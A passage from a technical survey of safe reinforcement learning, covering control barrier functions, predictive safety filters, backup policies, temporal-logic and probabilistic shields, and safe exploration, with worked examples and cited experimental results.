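A designer can train a policy first and add the filter afterwards, but the training then doesn't account for the filter's corrections. Kushwaha and Biron classify the alternatives by where the barrier enters the learning process, for instance in the reward, the training loss or the filter.

The simplest option is to run the filter during training. This protects the agent while it explores, but the policy may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the filter always corrects them before they do harm. A second option is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes.

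A third approach treats the quadratic program as the last layer of the policy network and differentiates through it, so the policy learns from the effect of the corrected action. While the filter is active, however, a small change in the proposed action along the direction of the correction doesn't change the corrected action. In the car example, the filter changes proposed braking of either 0 or 2 m/s² to 2.5 m/s², so the gradient is zero and doesn't show which proposal was closer to 2.5. Adding a penalty for corrections provides the missing gradient.

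Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, combined the filter with a penalty. The penalty grows with the amount by which the proposed action breaks the barrier condition and with its distance from the filtered action. They first trained a simulated point robot to reach a goal among obstacles, using the closed-form filter in 4,096 parallel environments. They then measured how often each policy succeeded in 1,000 random test environments:

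| Training method | Filter on in testing | Filter off in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only the filter came to depend on it and, when it was removed, did worse than the policy trained with no protection. The penalty provided most of the benefit that remained without the filter, since the gap between 92.7% for the combination and 91.9% for the penalty alone could be due to chance in 1,000 tests. Combining the filter and penalty had a clearer advantage when random disturbances affected the robot's motion, with 91.7% against 87.6%. The filter also prevented collisions during training, which a penalty alone cannot do.

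Yang and colleagues then trained a walking policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran it on the real robot without a filter, because noisy state estimates and limited onboard computing make a filter hard to run. One barrier used in training was the distance between the robot, treated as a point moving in the plane, and the nearest obstacle. Another was the distance between the swinging foot and the next stair. The robot steered around obstacles even when its velocity command pointed at them, and it climbed stairs 0.3 metres high. With a policy trained without barriers, it caught its feet on those stairs and stumbled.

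These demonstrations have no reported failure rates, and no safety theorem applies to them. Yang and colleagues prove a bound for a point whose velocity the filter controls directly. After k steps of length Δt, h stays above (1 − αΔt)^k h(0) minus an error that vanishes as the steps get shorter. The bound requires an active filter and a robot that moves as the simplified model predicts. The humanoid had no filter, and the model omits its legs, balance and contact with the ground. For the humanoid, the barrier provided training signals. The 7.3% failure rate in the point-robot test without a filter shows that a policy can learn most of the safe behavior from a barrier and still violate the constraint.

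## Predictive safety filters and backup policies

Valid barrier functions are hard to find for complicated robots, and a predictive safety filter needs less preparation. At each step, it uses a model of the dynamics to check whether the system could still reach a known safe state after taking the proposed action.

### Planning a way back to safety

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, built such a filter from model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, applies the first action and then plans again. The engineer first chooses a terminal set, a small set of states from which a known controller can respect the constraints forever. For the car, it can be the states in which the car is standing still. At every step, the filter searches for N actions a₀, …, a_{N−1} that

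minimise |a₀ − a_task|²

subject to three conditions:

- The predicted states start at the current state and follow the model, so s_{i+1} = f(s_i, a_i).
- Every predicted state is in the allowed set, and every action is within the actuator limits.
- The last state, s_N, is in the terminal set.

The filter leaves the proposed action unchanged if it can begin such a plan, and otherwise applies the closest action that can. If no N-step plan exists, the filter falls back on the last valid plan, which is now one step shorter, and solves the same problem over that shorter horizon.

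To prove safety, suppose the filter finds a plan and applies its first action, a₀. If the model is exact, the system moves to the predicted state s₁, and the remaining N − 1 actions still respect every constraint and end in the terminal set. The filter therefore has a valid plan of N − 1 steps, even if no N-step plan exists from s₁. If it keeps failing to find a new N-step plan, it can follow the rest of the old one until the system reaches the terminal set and the known controller takes over. If that controller also keeps the system inside the terminal set, the filter can add one of the controller's actions to the end of the old plan, so an N-step plan always exists, a property called recursive feasibility.

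The horizon limits the speeds that the filter can certify. If the car must be standing still after one second, it can lose at most 5 m/s, so the filter cannot certify any speed above 5 m/s, however far away the wall is. With ten steps of 0.1 seconds, a car that starts from rest never exceeds 4.5 m/s, because after each action it must be able to stop in the nine steps that remain. Allowing 20 m/s takes a horizon of 41 steps. A larger terminal set would also help. If it contained every state with v² ≤ 10x, one step would be enough, but the engineer would then already have the largest safe set.

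### Allowing for model error

The proof fails if the system does not arrive exactly at s₁. For models estimated from data, Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the constraints along the plan. At step i, every limit shrinks by the fraction

ε_i = ε(1 − ρ^{i/2}) / (1 − ρ^{1/2})

where ε sets the size of the margin and ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly feedback could correct a deviation from the plan. The filter also keeps its plans in regions where the model is accurate enough. If the model error stays within a sufficiently small bound with probability p, the constraints hold at all times with at least that probability. The theorem proves that such a bound exists for every ε, but it does not supply a number.

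They tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up to 180 degrees without passing 185. They chose ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99 by sampling simulations, which makes the limits 38% tighter by the end of a 20-step plan. The terminal set was a region around the hanging position, where the pendulum needs no control. After eight episodes, or 30 seconds of experience, the agent had learned the swing-up without violating the constraints, and the filter intervened less often as the model improved. The same learning policy violated them when run without the filter.

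Even small model errors can leave the filter without a valid plan. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) add a second planning problem whose plans may violate the constraints at a penalty. This problem always has a solution, and they prove that its solutions steer the system back towards states where the original filter works.

### Simulating a backup policy

Solving for a plan at every step can be slow. Osbert Bastani's model predictive shielding replaces the search with a simulation of a fixed backup policy. The shield simulates the proposed action for one step and the backup policy after that. If the simulated system stays in the allowed set and reaches the terminal set in time, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it runs the backup policy, which is safe because the previous check already verified it. For the car, the backup policy could be full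 braking.

Backup barrier functions use the same simulation to build a barrier. Let φ_τ(s) be the state after the backup policy has run for τ seconds from s, let m be the raw margin to failure, and let m_B be the margin to the edge of the terminal set. The barrier is the smallest margin on the way to the terminal set or at its end:

h(s) = min{ min over τ ≤ T of m(φ_τ(s)), m_B(φ_T(s)) }

The filter applies the barrier condition separately to each margin in this formula, which requires computing how a small change in the current state would shift the whole simulated trajectory. For control-affine systems, the resulting conditions are linear in the action, so the filter is again a quadratic program. The backup action always satisfies these conditions, so the program has a solution even with actuator limits. In practice, the filter checks a finite number of points along the trajectory.

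This construction also avoids the chain of conditions that position constraints usually need. The current action changes the car's speed and therefore where the simulated braking would end, so it affects the barrier directly.

The choice of backup policy can make either method too cautious. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot in a corridor with a side pocket. An obstacle as wide as the corridor passed repeatedly at twice the robot's top speed, and the backup policy was to hide in the pocket. With model predictive shielding or a backup barrier, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached its goal.

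A third method, gatekeeper, looks for the longest time the task policy can run such that switching to the backup policy afterward is still safe. With gatekeeper, the robot hid once, then left the pocket and reached the goal. The task policy was in control for 87.5% of steps, compared with 55.3% under model predictive shielding and 28.8% under the backup barrier. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the task policy's action in every state where model predictive shielding does, because it also checks the switch after one step. Simulating switching times in parallel reduced the average computation time from about 11 milliseconds to 1.3. All three methods depend on the model and on a backup policy that can recover from many states.

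### PS2-RL: learning the backup policy

Hand-designed backup policies are easy to analyse but often recover from only a small part of the largest safe set. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) use RL to train a better backup policy with a two-phase method called PS2-RL.

The first phase starts from a small base set around an equilibrium, such as hovering, where a linear controller provably keeps the system safe. The backup policy learns to reach this set from outside. It receives a reward of 1 on arrival and nothing if it breaks a constraint first. With discount factor β, arriving after n steps earns a return of βⁿ, so the policy learns to arrive safely and as fast as possible. The filter simulates the trained network, so nobody has to verify it. The safe set excludes any state from which the network cannot recover.

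In the second phase, the task policy trains through the backup-barrier quadratic program, which is the network's last layer and acts as a projection layer.

The safety theorem holds for any task network, trained or not. If the system starts in a state from which the backup policy reaches the base set in time, every sampled state satisfies the constraints and every action respects the actuator limits. The theorem assumes that the dynamics are deterministic, control-affine and known exactly. Safety between samples also requires sufficiently smooth dynamics and fast enough updates. Yun and colleagues also prove that a network with this layer can still approximate any continuous policy that satisfies the backup-barrier conditions. The best safe policy may lie outside this class if the backup policy is poor.

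They tested PS2-RL on two simulated tasks whose target path leaves the allowed set, so no policy could follow it exactly and stay safe. In the first, a vehicle with three state variables had to stay within 1.8 metres of a lane's centre while tracking a path that swung 2.5 metres to each side. In the second, a quadrotor with ten state variables had to stay under a 3-metre ceiling while tracking a vertical loop that peaked at 3.5 metres. They trained every method with ten random seeds and tested each trained policy on 1,000 episodes. An episode counts as safe only if no state violates a constraint. Several baselines use soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard deep RL algorithm. CBF-RL is Yang and colleagues' method, here with its filter left on during testing.

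| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| SAC, high penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Lagrangian SAC | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Constrained policy optimization | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| CBF-RL | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
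| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The errors are root-mean-square values, averaged over the middle half of the seeds. Among the methods that were always safe, PS2-RL with the learned backup had the lowest error in the table. On the vehicle task, its speed error was higher than with the hand-designed backup (0.80 against 0.43 m/s), because the reward put much more weight on sideways error.

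The 100% safety figures are weak evidence about real robots because the simulator followed the same equations as the filter. The theorem already rules out violations under those conditions, so the figures mainly confirm that the implementation works. The tracking errors are more informative because the theorem does not cover them. Lagrangian SAC and constrained policy optimization limit average cost and are not designed to prevent every violation, but their results were also erratic. On both tasks, each had at least one seed with no safe episodes. SAC with a high penalty has no guarantee but was nearly as safe as PS2-RL, with a worst violation of 4 millimetres on the quadrotor. However, its position error was about twice that of PS2-RL.

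Some of the baselines also had disadvantages. On the quadrotor, CBF-RL's barrier could adjust only the thrust, although a fast loop depends on rotation. Model predictive shielding used a task policy trained without the shield. Its violations on the vehicle task seem to come from rapid switching between the task and backup policies near the lane's edge.

### Which parts of PS2-RL matter

The learned backup policy enlarged the safe set. On the quadrotor, it could recover from 84% of the test states, compared with 60% for the hand-designed policy. For states near the ceiling, the figures were 69% and 36%. On the vehicle task, the safe set grew from 23% to 33% of the tested region with a one-second horizon. In a separate test with a three-second horizon and a speed of 5 m/s, the learned set covered 98% of the largest safe set, as computed by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

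Yun and colleagues tested the projection layer on the best-tracking of the ten quadrotor policies. When they switched the layer off after training, the quadrotor crossed the ceiling in all 1,000 episodes, by an average of 0.49 metres at the highest point. The network had come to rely on the layer, as the policy trained with only a filter did in the CBF-RL experiments. When they added the layer to a policy trained without it, every episode was safe, so the layer provides safety even without training through it. Training through the layer improved performance, reducing the position, velocity and attitude errors by 45%, 44% and 41% compared with adding it after training.

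Training the quadrotor policies on one graphics card took about 40 minutes for the first phase and 13 hours for the second. Each decision took 0.62 milliseconds. Adding two side walls nearly tripled the number of inequalities in the quadratic program, from 110 to 312, but raised the decision time only to 0.82 milliseconds, and all 10,000 test episodes remained safe. The computation needed for the simulation grows roughly with the cube of the state dimension, whereas the computation for a reachability grid grows exponentially. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics, constraints based on camera images and hardware tests to future work.

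### Filters with learned models

If no reliable equations exist, the filter can predict with neural networks trained on the agent's experience. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) presents UPSi, a filter that uses an ensemble of five networks, each of which predicts the next state and its random variation. Where the networks disagree, they probably had too little training data, so UPSi keeps its plans in regions where they agree. It also surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid meant to contain every state the system could reach, and requires the whole ellipsoid to satisfy the constraints.

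Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the ellipsoids contain all reachable states if, in these regions, the ensemble has no systematic error and never underestimates the noise. The proof also assumes known bounds on the noise and on how sharply the dynamics can curve. In simulations of a pole balanced on a cart, with these bounds given, 100,000 trajectories stayed inside the ellipsoids.

The version they used for RL drops several of these requirements, and they state that the simplifications "break the formal guarantees". It still led to fewer violations during training than an earlier ensemble filter. On the cart and pole, UPSi failed to find a plan at 0.75% of steps, compared with 7.15% for the earlier filter. But on a drone with 12 state variables, each plan took 10 to 26 seconds to compute, which is far too slow for flight.

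Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn both the barrier and the dynamics. Their controller samples many plans and discards those in which the expected barrier value, minus a deduction for noise, falls below κ times its previous value at any step. They prove an upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps. The bound applies if the learned safe set lies inside the true one and each action has enough slack to cover the model error. An agent that knows neither the dynamics nor the true safe set cannot confirm either condition. If five attempts produce no acceptable plan, the controller drops the barrier constraint and maximises the predicted safety margin instead.

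The bound weakens quickly with time because it depends on κ^K. The bound can be very small over the 25 steps of a plan, but one of their tasks lasts 1,000 steps with κ = 0.95, which makes κ^K about 5 × 10⁻²³ and the bound practically 1. It therefore gives no assurance for a whole episode.

### Learning the quadratic program itself

For a linear system, the predictive filter is a quadratic program whose constraints depend on the model. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead learns these constraints by trial and error, using a reward that penalises violations and changes to the proposed action. Because the filter is still a quadratic program, its optimal action satisfies known algebraic conditions. A second optimisation problem can use these conditions to search for a state in a chosen safe set, and a proposed action, for which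 the filter lets the system leave the set. If a solver proves that no such case exists, the set is safe for any task policy.

This certificate holds only for linear dynamics. The solver needs the system matrices to compute it, so only the training is model-free. The certificate also assumes that the filter solves its program to optimality, but Yin and colleagues found that about ten solver iterations were enough in practice.

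The learned filter had no violations in tests on three simulated systems: a cart and pole, a set of connected water tanks, and a double integrator (a point mass controlled by its acceleration). The certificate would not apply to the cart and pole because its simulated dynamics were nonlinear. The ordinary predictive filter became infeasible on the double integrator and the cart and pole when the proposed actions were very noisy.

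Yin and colleagues attribute these failures to the ordinary filter's short horizon. However, recursive feasibility rules out such failures, whatever actions are proposed, if the model is exact, the terminal set is invariant and a valid plan exists at the start. The double integrator is linear, and the noise was added before the filter, so it changed only the proposed actions. The baseline in that test therefore probably did not meet these conditions. The comparison is better evidence that the learned filter outperforms this implementation than that it outperforms predictive filters in general.

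## Shields built from temporal-logic specifications

The filters described so far keep a system inside a set of allowed states. Many safety rules instead concern the order or timing of events, such as "after picking up a parcel, reach the depot within five steps". Whether a robot is about to break this rule depends on when it picked up the parcel as well as on its position. A shield can enforce such rules if the environment has a finite model. Engineers usually compute the shield before the agent starts, so at run time the shield only looks up the allowed actions.

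### Formulas and bad prefixes

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes sequences of states. It starts from simple statements such as "crash" or "depot", which are true or false in each state, and combines them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "implies" (→) and operators for time. The main ones are G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). For example:

- G ¬crash: the robot never crashes.
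- G (parcel → F≤5 depot): whenever the robot picks up a parcel, it reaches the depot within five steps.
- F goal: the robot eventually reaches its goal.

In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) wrote rules of this kind for the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. One rule, G (diver → F≤30 surface), requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver.

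A formula belongs to the safety fragment of LTL if every violation can be detected after finitely many steps. The sequence up to that point is called a bad prefix, and no continuation of it can satisfy the formula. The first two formulas in the list are safety formulas. The third is a liveness formula, because a robot that has not reached its goal after a million steps may still get there. Shields need further assumptions to enforce liveness.

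### From a formula to a table of allowed actions

Every safety formula has a finite automaton that recognises its bad prefixes. At each step, the automaton reads which statements are true and changes state accordingly. For the parcel rule, it needs seven states: one for "no delivery due", five for the number of steps left, and one for "violated". The automaton for the 30-step rule in Seaquest has 31 states.

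Suppose the robot moves on this grid:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | depot | ice | pickup |
| **B** | dry | dry | dry |

At each step, the robot moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. It picks up a parcel when it enters A3. Any move off the ice may fail and leave the robot where it is.

The next step is to combine the automaton with the model of the environment. Each state of this product pairs a cell with an automaton state, which gives 6 × 7 = 42 states. The timing rule then becomes a requirement that the robot never enter a state containing "violated".

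If the designer doesn't know how likely a move off the ice is to fail, the product becomes a safety game between the robot, which picks actions, and an opponent, which decides whether each such move fails. To solve the game, an algorithm first marks the violated states as dangerous. It then adds every state in which the opponent can answer each of the robot's actions with a move to a dangerous state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. Könighofer and colleagues note that the running time is linear in the size of the game.

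With one step left, a robot carrying a parcel is safe only in B1, from which it can reach the depot. The ice is also next to the depot, but the move from the ice to the depot may fail. With two steps left, B2 is also safe. Three steps add B3, and four add A3. The ice is unsafe however many steps are left, because the opponent can hold the robot there until the deadline.

The shield allows an action if none of its possible outcomes is dangerous. For a robot that has just picked up a parcel, this gives the following table:

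| Cell | Steps left | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 5 | wait, south |
| A3 | 4 | south |
| B3 | 4 | wait, west |
| B3 | 3 | west |
| B2 | 3 | wait, west |
| B2 | 2 | west |
| B1 | 2 | wait, north |
| B1 | 1 | north |

The dry route takes four steps, so the robot has time to wait once. Before the pickup, the shield allows every action, including walking across the ice.

Safety follows by the same induction as for reachability filters, because every safe state has at least one action that leads only to safe states. The shield is also maximally permissive, meaning it never changes an action of a policy that already rules out violations. Alshiekh and colleagues established both properties for shields of this kind.

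### Pre-shielding and post-shielding

A pre-shield gives the agent the list of allowed actions before it chooses, while a post-shield replaces the agent's chosen action if it is forbidden.

Pre-shielding leaves the final choice to the learning algorithm, but the algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions. Könighofer and colleagues mention suitable versions of deep Q-learning and proximal policy optimization (PPO). Post-shielding works with any algorithm, but it can slow exploration and confuse the agent about which action earned a reward. If the robot proposes to step onto the ice and the shield sends it south, the reward that follows results from moving south. Training on the action the robot actually took solves this problem. The shield can also interfere less by choosing a similar action or the agent's second choice.

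A fixed shield does not stop learning algorithms from converging, because the environment and the shield together form another MDP. It can also speed up learning. In Könighofer and colleagues' simulation, a drone had to deliver packages while a second drone might try to hit it. The shielded agent never collided and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed, although both ended with similar rewards. But a shield can slow learning too, because experience of unsafe states sometimes helps an agent generalise.

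### Why a limit on each action does not limit total risk

The safety game treats unlikely events as if they were certain. Suppose each attempt to move off the ice fails with probability 10%. A robot that steps onto the ice with four steps left has four attempts to reach the depot. It would miss the deadline only once in 10,000 trips, but the shield still sends it the long way round.

A probabilistic shield tolerates some risk. Könighofer and colleagues define an action's risk as the probability of a violation within a set number of steps if the agent acts as safely as possible after taking the action. Their shield allows the action if this risk is at most a threshold ε. They tested it on a drone that had to fly between buildings in gusty wind. With thresholds of 3% and 5%, the agent learned faster and collected more reward than with no shield or with a threshold of zero. The zero threshold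 forced the drone to take a long detour.

However, ε limits only the risk of each action, so the risk over a whole run can be higher. Suppose ε is 10%, and at each of four steps the agent can either act safely or take a shortcut that has a 10% chance of ending in a crash. The shield allows the shortcut every time, because the agent could still act safely afterwards. An agent that takes all four shortcuts crashes with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge and accept this problem, because methods that count past risks tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

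Goodall and Belardinelli instead use a different threshold at each step, chosen so that the thresholds add up to ε. An allowed action then raises the risk of following the backup policy to at most that step's threshold. If the backup policy has no risk at the start, the total risk is at most ε. Their theorem also covers backup policies that start with any risk below ε, but this initial risk can add to the risk from later actions and push the total above ε. If the first step is unavoidable and has a 9% risk, and the shield later allows an action with an 8% risk, the total is about 16%, even if the thresholds add up to only 10%.

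### No shield is both safe and maximally permissive

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that a shield cannot always both keep the total risk below a threshold and leave every safe policy unrestricted. For any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield does both.

In the example, the threshold is 0.5. A coin flip sends the agent left or right, and each side offers one harmless action and one fatal action. A policy that takes the fatal action on only one side, whether left or right, fails half the time, which meets the threshold. A policy that takes it on both sides always fails.

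Suppose the coin sends the agent left, and the agent proposes the fatal action. If the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with the safe policy that takes the fatal action only on the left. If the shield allows it, it must block the fatal action on the right, where it interferes with the safe policy that takes the fatal action only on the right. The correct decision depends on what the agent would have done on the other side, which the shield cannot observe. Remembering past risks does not help, because neither path contains any risk before the final action.

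With a threshold of zero the difficulty disappears, since an action that can lead to a violation is unacceptable whatever the agent does elsewhere.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues propose three kinds of shield that each give up part of the ideal.

The **optimistic shield** assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every path it did not take. It keeps a running total of the risk the agent has added, weighting the risk of each choice by the probability of reaching it, and blocks any choice that would push the total past the threshold. It therefore never interferes with a safe policy, but it does not guarantee that the total risk stays below the threshold. In the example, the fatal action on the left adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the shield allows it, and it allows the fatal action on the right for the same reason.

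The **pessimistic shield** assumes the most dangerous behaviour on the other paths and allows risk only after the agent has made enough safe choices to compensate. In the example, it blocks both fatal actions. The threshold always holds, but the shield also blocks many safe policies.

A **saturated shield** is safe but would become unsafe if it allowed even one more policy. For example, a shield can allow the fatal action with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right, so the total risk is at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. Each value of p gives a different saturated shield, and none of them allows every policy that another allows.

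Heck and colleagues approach a saturated shield step by step. They start with the classical shield, which allows only the safest actions, and go through a log of the agent's past choices. They add a choice to the shield if even the most dangerous policy it would then allow stays within the threshold. The order matters, because a useless choice early in the log can leave too little of the allowed risk for a better one later.

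The shield can also learn online from the agent's episodes, but it may change only between episodes. If it changed during an episode of the coin example, it would allow the fatal action on the left whenever the coin landed left, and the fatal action on the right whenever it landed right. The policy that takes the fatal action on both sides would then always fail.

They tested these shields on simulated agents with fixed policies. The table shows the results for an agent that ignored safety, with a threshold of 20%. Each entry gives the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed, followed by the probability of reaching a bad state.

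| Shield | Drone, 1,859 states | Drone, 87,000 states | Power management, 797 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 20.7%, 0% | 16.0%, 0% | 77.1%, 0% |
| Limit on each action's added risk | 100%, 24.0% | 91.5%, 13.9% | 100%, 47.9% |
| Built online | 53.8%, 16.0% | 73.3%, 19.7% | 87.0%, 6.2% |
| Built from a log | 65.6%, 20.0% | 74.3%, 20.0% | 90.8%, 9.7% |
| Built from a log, no memory | 23.9%, 5.4% | 16.0%, 0% | 92.4%, 15.5% |

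The shield that limits each action exceeded the threshold in two of the three models. In the third, it was the most permissive shield and stayed within the threshold, but nothing guaranteed that it would. The pessimistic shield was about as restrictive as the classical one. The log-based shields were usually close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 construction steps.

Shields that depend on the agent's full history learn little from an agent that rarely repeats itself. When an agent moved at random in the smaller drone model, the online and log-based shields allowed 72% of actions, the same as the classical shield, while the memoryless shield allowed 81%. An agent in training also keeps changing its behaviour, so results for fixed policies may overstate how much freedom these shields would give it.

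### Letting the agent divide a violation budget

In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) give the agent itself the task of dividing the risk. They add a violation budget b to the state, which is the probability of a violation that the agent may still incur. The budget starts at the overall threshold p. At each step, the agent chooses an action and also a budget b(s′) for every state s′ that might come next. The shield accepts the choice if

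b(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′, and E[b(s′)] ≤ b(s)

where β(s) is the lowest achievable probability of a violation from state s. The expectation also covers any random choice between actions.

These two conditions are enough to prove safety. The expected budget starts at p and never rises. The budget must be 1 in an unsafe state because β is 1 there. The expected budget is therefore at least the probability of having reached an unsafe state, so that probability is at most p.

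The shield needs β or an upper bound on it. Value iteration, the usual algorithm, approaches β from below, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use interval iteration, which computes both lower and upper bounds. They prove that with the exact β, the best policy behind the shield is as good as the best safe policy without it. With an upper bound instead, the gap between the two shrinks to zero as the bound tightens, if some policy stays strictly below the threshold.

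They trained agents with PPO in six simulated tasks whose models had from 81 to more than 100,000 states, with thresholds between 0.1% and 5%. The shielded agents met the safety requirement throughout training. They usually learned slightly more slowly than unshielded ones, and much more slowly when the direct route to the goal was too risky. Constrained policy optimization and a Lagrangian version of PPO also seemed to learn the constraint, but neither achieved high rewards in every task.

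Choosing a budget for every possible next state makes the learning problem larger. Goodall and Belardinelli compared a shield that works this way with their own, which uses a fallback policy and leaves the agent's set of actions unchanged. Both shields used the exact transition probabilities. Their shield led to higher returns in all four tasks, for example 26.3 against 19.0 in a grid world with bombs. In another task, its measured safety was 95.1%, below the required 96% but within the reported error.

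### Why the two theorems do not conflict

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the budget shield to models that give only a range for each transition probability, such as models estimated from data. They call their shield "sound and optimal", meaning that it admits every safe policy and no unsafe ones. This seems to be what Heck and colleagues proved impossible.

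For Heck and colleagues, a shield receives only the history so far and the agent's proposed choice of action. A budget shield also requires the agent to declare how it will divide the remaining risk among the possible next states, before it knows which of them will occur.

In the coin example, the budget before the flip is 0.5. A policy that is fatal only on the left declares a budget of 1 for the left and 0 for the right, and a policy that is fatal only on the right declares the reverse. Both average 0.5, so the shield accepts them, and after the flip it uses the declared budget to determine which fatal action to allow. A policy that is fatal on both sides would have to declare 1 for each, which averages 1, so the shield rejects it before the coin lands. Without declarations, the shield could not tell the three policies apart until the flip.

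The two results also define permissiveness differently. Heck and colleagues require the shield to leave every safe policy unchanged in the original MDP. The budget shield is optimal if, for every safe policy, some accepted policy in the enlarged MDP earns at least as much reward. The exact version of this result again needs the exact β. If the shield works on a simplified model that merges several real states into one, the history in the simplified model must also determine the real history.

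The budget shield therefore does not avoid the impossibility theorem for an existing agent that outputs only actions, since the budgets would have to come from another source. A fixed rule for dividing them would give a safe shield of the kind that Heck and colleagues study, so by their theorem it would have to block some safe policies.

### Budgets with a learned cost critic

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) applies the budget idea when no model is available. Its method, ProSh, limits the expected discounted cost of a CMDP instead of the probability of a violation. A neural network, the backup critic, estimates the lowest cost achievable after each action. If the agent's proposal would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in enough of the action the critic rates safest to bring the expected cost within it.

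The guarantee depends on the critic's largest error Δ over all states and actions. If the starting budget is at least the lowest cost that the critic considers achievable, the expected cost is at most

budget + 2Δ/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.1, the permitted excess is 20, twice the budget of 10 used in four of the six tasks tested. An agent that learns the critic from experience also cannot directly measure Δ.

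ProSh divides the budget among the next states by a fixed rule that gives each one the same amount above its estimated minimum cost. In the coin example, with a cost of 1 for a fatal action and no discounting, each side would get 0.5. The agent could then take each fatal action half the time, but it could not always take one and never the other, even if the first earned much more reward. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore prove optimality only for deterministic environments, where each action has one possible next state and the budget does not have to be divided.

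ProSh was tested on six Safety Gymnasium tasks with three random seeds each. Its average cost stayed below the limit throughout training on two running tasks, and after a few steps on two tasks that involve driving in circles. On the two tasks with hazards on the way to a goal, ProSh was safer than every other method except a Sauté version of PPO, which earned almost no reward. ProSh earned less reward on these two tasks than constrained policy optimization.

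Other methods also replace the model with a learned estimate. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, for example, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that a whole multi-step manoeuvre will end safely.

### Tools and model sizes

Tempest, which extends the probabilistic model checker Storm, computes shields for MDPs and for games with several players. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) write in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that they know of no other tool that builds shields for probabilistic environments. Their Python library TempestPy connects Tempest to Gymnasium, the standard interface for RL environments.

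The user writes a model in the PRISM language and a query such as Pmin=? [F<=15 "unsafe"], which returns the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. The library computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training. The user then sets a threshold and chooses a pre-shield or a post-shield. Unless the model and the environment use the same variables, the user must also write a function that maps the agent's observations to model states. If an observation maps to the wrong state, the shield looks up the actions for that state instead of the correct one.

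Pranger and Könighofer provide grid worlds with slippery tiles and moving adversaries, and generate the PRISM models automatically to make modelling easier. In one of these worlds, a shield with a threshold of zero let the agent learn to reach its goal while avoiding an adversary, which an unshielded agent never learned to do reliably. Pranger and Könighofer write that their shields provably enforce the chosen threshold, but a threshold above zero applies to each action separately, so the total risk can exceed it, as with the four shortcuts.

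TempestPy stores every state of the model explicitly, which restricts it to small state spaces. Könighofer and colleagues state that the best shielding methods handle environments with billions of states, but the largest models in the experiments on probabilistic shields described here had about 100,000. A shield's model can be much smaller than its environment because it can omit anything that does not affect safety. In the Pacman task that Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall used, the model covers the positions and directions of the player and one ghost but leaves out the coins. Each coin included would double the number of states, so 50 coins would multiply it by about 10¹⁵. A rule that depends on history can enlarge the model by a factor of up to the number of automaton states, which is 31 for the Seaquest rule.

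## Exploring safely when the dynamics are unknown

A shield needs a model of the environment, but people often use reinforcement learning because they don't have one. An agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot guarantee that even its first action is safe. Suppose a robot has two buttons, one harmless and one that destroys it, and it can't tell which is which. Any rule it uses to pick a button is dangerous in some possible world. If instead each button could be harmless or fatal independently of the other, even a hundred safe presses of the left button would give no information about the right one.

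*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls safety without prior knowledge "generally ill-posed". Every method with a guarantee starts from a set of safe states, a safe policy, earlier data, or an assumption that similar actions have similar effects, and most need several of these.

### Keeping a way back

Many exploration algorithms assume that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) object in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most physical systems would break before the agent had explored much. They turn the assumption into a constraint by allowing only policies that preserve the agent's ability to return.

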